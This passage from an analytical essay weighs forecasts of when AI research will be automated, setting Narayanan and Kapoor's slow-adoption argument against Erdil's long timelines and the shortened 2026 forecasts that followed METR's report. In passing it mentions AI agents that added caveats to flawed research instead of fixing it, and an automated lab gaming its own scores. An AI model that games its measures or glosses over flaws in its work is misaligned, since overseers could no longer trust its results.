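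Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. A longer gap between measurements would make the bias larger. In an example with invented numbers, a company compares models a year apart and finds its new algorithms about 3.3 times as efficient. Holding compute fixed reduces the gain to 2.5 times. The same correction would lower any estimate of *r* by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.9 would become 1.4 and one of 1.2 would become 0.9. If the real bias were that large, correcting for it could move estimates at the low end of the published range from above 1 to below 1.

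Ho and Whitfill, who produced that range, warned in November 2025 that the debate rests on data and assumptions shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A company could easily supply some of the missing numbers. It could report the indicators of spending and compute described earlier, and it could train a model with this year's algorithms on last year's amount of compute to measure directly how much the algorithms had improved.

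## Slow adoption and the case for a long period

The forecasts so far concern what AI will be able to do, but the best-known argument that there is plenty of time concerns how long people will take to use it. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect the changes to be very large but to come slowly, even if AI keeps improving fast.

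### The steps between a model and its effects

*Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' detailed reading of the essay, describes four stages that a new technology has to pass through. The examples in the table come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation based on the essay.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods and models | Large language models | AI can learn some skills only from real use |
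| Innovation, which turns a model into a product | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption by individuals | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn what the product is good for |
| Adaptation of organisations, laws and habits | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to agree to change |

Unreliability delays products because most customers can't use a tool that works only most of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Where mistakes are dangerous, cautious buyers also won't accept a product until it has a long record of safe use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false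 alarms.

Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little, and the big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

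The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers need to see how a product fails before they can improve it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but each round required cars to collect new data on real roads, and this took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to resemble driving more than chess. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how many of these AI developers can run.

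This argument concerns what happens after a model exists, so news about models barely affects it. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor develop their ideas, pointed out in September 2025 that people should not adopt their view because of a disappointing release or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Testing the argument requires looking at how people use AI.

### Adoption in late 2026

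Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

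The financial effects are smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that gain comes from the construction itself and would exist even if nobody found the AI useful.

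Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. The difference can be very large. A study in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

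Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports their case less than it seems to. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to thinking automatically. They rightly count this as a success for product design. But it also shows that a company can quickly remove an obstacle in its own product, such as a menu that people ignore, although it can't do the same with malpractice law or a hospital's purchasing rules.

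The late-2026 figures match a slow spread well, but they describe tools that people have to fit into existing work, and future AI might need less help. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that a more flexible AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to reorganise the job around the machine. A few bold companies might also adopt such an AI early and drive cautious competitors out of business. Nobody has adoption figures for an AI that can do a whole job, so current figures are much better evidence about the next few years of today's kind of AI than about what would follow TED-AI.

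### Decades to automate remote work

Some researchers expect the capability itself to take decades. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, and a 30% chance of this within ten. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, noted that most people would consider this forecast aggressive. Economists such as William Nordhaus thought AI might need more than a hundred years to surpass people at almost everything.

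Erdil uses wages and revenue to estimate the timeline, because no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The worldwide figure is about $20 trillion, allowing for less remote work in other countries. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom.

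In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Erdil says that the exact figure matters for the predicted date but not for the broader conclusion, because any slowdown would still mean a wait of several decades. A simple calculation suggests that the broader conclusion depends on the figure too. Suppose revenue has to double seven times, and the first doubling takes a year:

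| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |

A mild slowdown therefore adds only a few years. So far, AI companies' revenue shows no slowdown. In April 2025 Erdil put the whole AI industry's revenue at probably "low tens of billions" of dollars a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. That is faster than doubling every year, although one year of fast growth doesn't rule out a later slump like the one after the dotcom boom.

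Erdil also argues from computing power. AI learns less from each example than people do, so Erdil expects that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who now do it. A natural date for this is when AI's total computing power passes that of all human brains. Erdil estimates that this will take about 20 years if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had roughly a two-thousandth of the computing power of the world's brains. If that total grew 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of chips has recently, it would reach the level of the world's brains in six to seven years. The 20-year estimate therefore also depends on a slowdown, in this case in investment.

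Erdil's published estimate has not moved much since. The Dwarkesh Podcast gave 2045 or later as the estimate of Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, still put Erdil's median at 2045, but noted that Erdil's forecast had shifted earlier since 2023. Despite these long timelines, both Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will cause explosive growth once it has automated much of the economy.

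Erdil's claim that AI research is not much easier to automate than other remote work is the most important part of his case for iterative deployment, because if it is right, the Superhuman AI Researcher is also likely to be decades away. Erdil argues that a researcher does much more than write code and interpret experiments, and that research needs more data and compute as well as more thinking. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI already does a substantial share of the research tasks at the leading companies, while most businesses elsewhere report no effect on profit, which suggests that research is easier to partly automate than other work. But Erdil's claim is about automating the whole job, and AI agents still have poor research judgement.

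### Research does not wait for customers

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about all four stages, an AI company that uses its own model for its own research can skip most of the delay. It doesn't need a finished product, because its staff can use a rough internal version. The users are a few thousand people who are unusually good with software and keen to try the newest model. A failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't injure a patient, and no outside body has to license the AI before it runs experiments. The managers who would have to reorganise the work also want it to go faster.

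OpenAI already uses AI far more than the wider US workforce does. In the autumn when one US employee in six used AI daily, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per day. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe that companies will automate AI research from end to end. Later in May, in *Import AI 458* (2026), he concluded that if AI advances as far as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology.

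In the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra puts the same objection to Narayanan, saying that they are asking different questions. Narayanan asks when AI will have spread everywhere, which depends on the most conservative hospitals and law firms, while Cotra asks where the first explosive consequence will occur, which depends on whoever moves fastest. Cotra's main worry is that companies will use AI almost exclusively to build better AI, so that the rest of the world is little affected until very capable systems arrive within a few years.

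Narayanan replied that the effects on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about economic transformation. Even if the diffusion argument is right, the Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 while three-quarters of businesses still don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. But they conceded in 2025 that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve self-improvement.

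Kapoor and Narayanan also don't claim that slow adoption protects anyone from misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal, and accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. They replied in May 2026 that their argument about jobs depends on how fast AI diffuses, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They wrote that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They want governments to spend heavily on helping schools, hospitals and power grids withstand attacks. These institutions do have to go through that process, so slow diffusion could leave them behind.

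### What companies still need from the world outside

The counter-reply is that a laboratory can't automate research in isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor's team produced some evidence for this in 2026. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the questions the papers addressed. The team gave leading AI agents these questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

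The agents showed poor judgement. They proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers found flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge these limits, as well as their own reputation as sceptics, which led them to recruit collaborators with other views. They also say that nobody knows whether AI must be good at open-ended research before it can improve itself. The experiment is good evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher did not yet exist, but weak evidence about how long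 it will be until one does.

Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time because people don't like being test subjects. This is a strong reason to expect delays in medicine or law, but a weaker one for AI research, because an AI company is itself such an organisation and its staff generate the data that an automated researcher would need. The delay would matter more if research turned out to depend on broad abilities that AI can learn only outside AI companies.

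Narayanan has said it would count strongly against his belief in a speed limit if AI trained on games and simulations became good at open-ended work, or if an agent could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even at an impractical price. Cotra asked about a third case, in which outsiders could look inside AI companies and see staff deferring to AI across many areas, with AI working at the level of a team lead and controlling significant money. Narayanan called that "really strong evidence". Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. That is a step towards Cotra's case but falls well short of it, because a person still supervised the work.

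Companies also need revenue to buy computers. Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that companies' decisions to keep making models larger depend mainly on whether it makes business sense. If most customers continue to see no effect on profit, some will stop paying, and investors may lose patience. But this would have to happen very soon, while revenue is still growing quickly, to prevent automated research in 2027 or 2028. Weak demand is a more serious obstacle if automated research is five or ten years away and requires many times more spending.

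Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated laboratory could run into this problem if it became very good at raising scores but had no quick way to find out whether its models were better at anything else. Takeoff would then be slower, and people could learn more from deployed systems after the threshold, though the date of the threshold would stay the same.

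### Fewer lessons by the time they are needed

Slow adoption gives society longer to prepare for economic transformation, but it probably delays the automation of AI research only slightly. It also makes the time before AI can do that research less useful, because people learn from deployed AI only to the extent that they use it.

The sepsis tool, for example, had looked accurate in tests inside the company, and its faults came to light in hospitals. Rare faults take even more use to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical AI recommends a fatal dose for one patient in 100,000. If hospitals use it for a million patients a year, they should see about ten cases in that time, enough for somebody to notice a pattern. If they use it for 20,000 patients a year, they should see about one case every five years. If AI research were automated in two years, they would probably not have seen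 a case by then.

Uneven adoption also means that developers learn mostly from a narrow part of society. Computing firms use AI far more than most others, so developers learn much more about how it fails at writing code than about how it fails in classrooms, courts and small-town clinics. Careful institutions may be learning about systems that are already obsolete. If the length of tasks that the best models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold while a hospital spends a year testing one model.

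Heavy use inside AI companies partly makes up for this. The companies learn how AI agents do research with less and less supervision, which is the use that matters most for the threshold. But outsiders learn only what the companies disclose, and a company's programmers can't discover how a model affects patients or schoolchildren. Cotra fears that companies will develop a very flexible AI mostly through internal use and simulated environments, and only then apply it to the outside world. People would encounter it without having had the chance to prepare with weaker versions.

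Low adoption does have a safety benefit, because a faulty model harms fewer people when few depend on it, and an employer who uses AI only occasionally can easily stop. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage this kind of caution, and describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. They advise policymakers to worry less about how fast capabilities grow and to concentrate on deployment. That advice is sensible for anyone concerned with when AI will transform the economy, but rules that slow adoption in hospitals and schools without slowing the laboratories would not delay automated AI research. The world would reach that point with less experience of deployed AI.

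Encouraging everyone to adopt AI faster may not solve the problem either. It would produce more lessons, but customers' payments also fund the computers that companies use to train the next model. If companies spent the extra revenue on research, AI would be able to automate AI research sooner.

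## Comparing forecasts and checking their record

Published forecasts of how much time is left differ by more than a decade. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo said it was slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Both were guests on the same podcast episode, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and their forecasts were much closer when they discussed the same event. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that a feedback loop in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert within about three years, and Erdil gave 10–20%.

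### Putting forecasts on the same scale

Forecasters predict different milestones, but anyone who thinks one milestone must come before another has to consider the earlier one at least as likely by any given date. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If companies have to automate AI research first, Christiano must give that at least the same chance. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and Lifland and colleagues put it above 50%. The three forecasts of whether AI research will be automated in 2027 may therefore be quite close.

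Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who gives the forecast event a 50% chance if nobody does, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out, should put its overall probability at 35%.

Comparing a probability with a median is harder. If the chance of superintelligence were the same every month, a one-in-three chance within a year would imply a median of about 20 months. But the chance might be higher in the first year than afterward, if research either accelerates soon or hits a lasting obstacle. The median could then be many years away, so the table below leaves each forecast in its original form.

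Several other forecasts changed in 2026. Early in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

OpenAI's date is a goal, which it has described in two ways. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028, AI working with OpenAI's researchers may do "a significant fraction of our research". That is a low bar, since Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. In September, OpenAI gave the same month as its target for an automated AI researcher, which is much closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher.

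Large surveys of experts take longer to publish. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers with papers at top AI conferences. The table includes it to show how quickly such surveys can go out of date.

| Forecaster | Date made | Threshold | Forecast | Condition | Period from December 2026 |
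|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably under 13 months |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Roughly even odds of under 13 months |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | No slowdown | One chance in three of under a year |
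| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 | No slowdown | Probably under 25 months |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | – | One to two years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | – | Up to about three years |
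| OpenAI | June and September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast | 15 months |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Superintelligence through AI improving AI | 10–20% within three years | – | One chance in five to ten of under three years |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | – | About 13 years |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | Median 2038 | – | About 11 years |
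| Survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median about 2054 | – | None: AI did this in September 2026 |

Most of the forecasts for automated research fall within about two years, and the later dates are for thresholds that require AI to change much more of the world. But Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about more than definitions. Erdil doubts that AI working on a fixed supply of chips and data can keep accelerating its own progress, so he expects even superhuman AI research to lead to superintelligence much more slowly than Kokotajlo does.

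### How one group changed its mind

The AI Futures Project has published forecasts often enough for outsiders to check how they change with new evidence. Its April 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", described full automation of coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. These dates were earlier than the authors' median forecasts, but close to the dates most of them considered most likely.

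In December 2025 the group's new model predicted that coding would be automated about three years later than its old model had, mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The predicted dates have moved earlier three times since.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | New model, with less speed-up before full automation |
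| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 | Better evidence from labour uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled |

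The last row understates how much Lifland's forecast changed. In August he expected an Automated Coder in 2030, and three months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is a harder threshold, in 2027.

April's revision also reflected how useful coding agents had become. AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. Some respected researchers at AI companies expected automated research even sooner than AI Futures Project did, but the group gave their views little weight because many others disagreed.

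For their August forecast, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. Forecasts based on time horizons, coding speedup and revenue all gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

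Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for one unusually strong model, implied that the gain was doubling faster, about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because he deferred too much, in hindsight, to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Forecasters should change their forecasts as new evidence arrives, but if the changes keep going in the same direction, the forecasters are probably reacting too little each time. Three changes in a row towards earlier dates are only weak evidence of this, since three random changes would all go the same way one time in four. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the field in general, writing that many people were making changes in November that they should have made months before.

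Kokotajlo's wide uncertainty also makes the size of the swings less alarming. In August he gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. With a range of more than three years, the median could reasonably move by seven months, as it had since April. The November swing is harder to excuse, because the speed-up that METR reported was very unlikely under the group's model. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later by assuming a smaller speed-up, and that assumption proved wrong.

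The revisions are therefore good reason to distrust the group's exact dates, but less reason to distrust its ranges. They also show that the group's forecasts can be out of date within three months.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

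Many of the figures come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. His forecasts on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which test mathematics and programming, were higher than most of the panel's, so most of the other panelists missed by more than he did.

| What people were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
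| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
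| The largest AI company's annual revenue | "AI 2027": $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were much further off on mathematics. They expected one event to take about 30 years, and it happened in less than two. Todd did little better, giving the same event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

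Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. After a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next comparable improvement takes it closer to 8% than to 6%.

"AI 2027" does well in this comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group raised its estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

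Todd wrote an essay in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has some interest in finding that the optimists were right. The result also depends on which predictions are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the loudest public claims, had graded five by September and judged four of them wrong. Those four were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was judged correct.

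Five claims chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but the pattern fits Todd's table. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's test scores and sales would rise. The failed claims, whose dates were too early, were mostly about AI doing people's jobs or surpassing people in general.

### From benchmarks to automated research

No one has a record of predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, because none has existed. Todd's results are useful for judging such predictions only if the same mistake affects both them and the forecasts Todd examined. It probably does to some extent, since someone who underestimates how fast AI improves will tend to predict dates that are too late for everything that depends on it.

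But the surprises were mostly in work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A forecaster could therefore have greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks while being about right on how useful AI is to a researcher.

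The record of "AI 2027" also shows that the two are only loosely connected. In an early grading, progress averaged 65% of the predicted pace. Benchmarks and data centres did much to keep the average that high, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November, if METR is right, the boost was five months ahead of the scenario, which the earlier average had given little reason to expect.

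It seems reasonable to move a panel's date for an Automated Coder earlier based on Todd's results, because software is easy to check and the panels have underestimated how fast AI would progress at it. His results are much weaker evidence about research judgement, which a Superhuman AI Researcher needs.

Company leaders' predictions are a different problem. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Todd's rule of multiplying the wait by one to three would widen that to between 2026 and about 2034, which is too wide to plan around. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's version of the prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true, and the test is now only months away.

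### One report behind many forecasts

In November, half a dozen well-informed people moved their dates earlier within about two weeks. They were mostly reacting to the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest source of their change, and Patel opened his argument with it. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another reaction to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström then wrote, in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), that listening to Christiano had led him to move his own dates even earlier.

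Suppose that five forecasters each have a one in four chance of being misled by their evidence. All five will be misled about one time in a thousand if their evidence is independent, but one time in four if they all rely on the same report.

Outsiders also can't fully check the report, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. The LessWrong contributor invertedpassion, in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), adds that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and benefits from appearing to accelerate. That is a fair warning about Anthropic's own charts, but it is less convincing about METR's conclusion, because METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had *understated* the acceleration.

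The November forecasts have some support besides METR. Patel says he changed his mind over three months, largely by watching AI solve mathematical problems and considering what that implied for AI research. OpenAI's figures on how many research tasks its agents finish come from a different company. Mowshowitz thinks what Anthropic and OpenAI have said about their own work should have been enough without METR. If METR turned out to be wrong, many of these dates should move later, but probably not all the way back to where they were in the summer.

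### What the sceptics get right

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that many people drew together. He finds strong evidence that AI research will be automated sooner, at least "if we take the METR report at face value". He finds only moderate support for the conclusion that automated research will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence, since a shortage of compute could still slow research down later. Erdil's doubts are about this second conclusion, so METR's report does little to resolve them.

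In *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. Lambert is right that insiders who talk mostly to each other provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent observers would. However, he wrote before METR published, and company culture can't explain a change in benchmark scores.

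Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answers several readers, including one who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but replies that AI research may be an exception because its results are easy to measure. Once AI can do that research, he expects it to fix the other weaknesses.

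Another reader, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work of building AGI is deciding what to measure and turning vague goals into targets a model can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he paid for, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs. Machine-learning researchers made most of the data improvements themselves, by filtering text and generating more of it, so an automated researcher could presumably do the same.

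The reply works well for pretraining, where predicting text has long been a reliable target, but less well for abilities that current models lack. In METR's tests, models were still poor at designing evaluations, the skill Wu is talking about. Her objection is a good reason to keep a substantial probability on automated research arriving after 2028.

Mowshowitz thinks the November changes went in the right direction, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He calls that date a realistic possibility and wants plans that still work if superintelligence takes longer.

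### Planning on a range of dates

Even the sceptics' dates are early by past standards, and Erdil's 2040 would once have been a short timeline. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2025 that "long" timelines to advanced AI had become "crazy short". In Toby Ord's retelling for Forethought, a short timeline used to mean ten to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30. Now many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in ten or 20 years.

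Ord argues that people should hold a wide range of timelines rather than a short or a long one. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Most of those forecasters also have wide ranges. Ord's 80% range for AI that transforms the world runs from three years to 100. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he said he could not rule out nine months.

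The median alone doesn't show how a forecast's probability is spread over time. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, and his colleague Brendan Halstead's was 14 months later, in January 2029. Yet both gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027, so someone preparing for an early arrival would have had the same five months under either forecast. Their forecasts for a late arrival were much further apart. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead didn't reach 90% until January 2050.

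An invented example shows how this affects preparation. Two forecasters both give a median of four years. The first gives a 20% chance of three years, 60% of four and 20% of five. The second gives 20% for one year, 15% for two, 20% for four, 25% for ten and 20% for 25. A government is considering two projects:

| Project | Chance of finishing in time, first forecast | Chance of finishing in time, second forecast |
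|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that take 18 months to set up | 100% | 80% |
| A training programme for inspectors that takes six years | 0% | 45% |

An official who hears only "four years" would not hurry the tests and would cancel the training programme. Under the second forecast, both decisions could be serious mistakes, because there is a one in five chance that the tests would come too late and an almost 50% chance that the inspectors would be ready in time.

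Ord draws similar lessons. He argues that governments should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early, when the world is least ready, even if it probably won't, just as a mayor should prepare for a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. But slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He wants different people to specialise in different dates, so that the field as a whole covers the range of possible dates.

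A broad forecast still has to change with the evidence. Ord's figures, which predate METR's report, put the chance of transformative AI within three years at only 10%, whereas Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at one in three. If METR is roughly right, some of Ord's probability should move to the early years. Someone who raised the chance of arrival within five years from one in five to one in two would value the book at half of what it would be worth if there were no chance of arrival that soon, but might still write it.

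The range for iterative deployment should also start earlier than Ord's, because AI could take over AI research well before it doubles the pace of science as a whole. Ord thinks a superintelligence trained in a data centre might be like a brilliant graduate with no work experience, and that it could need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level in other jobs. That extra time would help society adapt, but it would come after people had stopped doing AI research.

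## Counting what can be learned in the time

Whether eight months is a long time depends on how long people need to learn something from a deployed AI system and act on it. The basic calculation is a division:

number of learning cycles = available period ÷ length of one cycle

Suppose a developer needs two months to release a model, see how it fails and release a corrected one, while a legislature needs two years to bring a rule into force after a new harm appears. Only complete cycles count, because an unfinished inquiry doesn't protect anyone.

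| Available period | Complete two-month developer cycles | Complete two-year legislative cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 | 0 |
| 2 years | 12 | 1 |
| 10 years | 60 | 5 |

Several forecasters expect automated AI research in 2027, and eight months from now is August of that year. Ten years is closer to the sceptics' dates. A developer gets some practice in either period. A legislature that starts from a new problem has time for five attempts in ten years but none in eight months.

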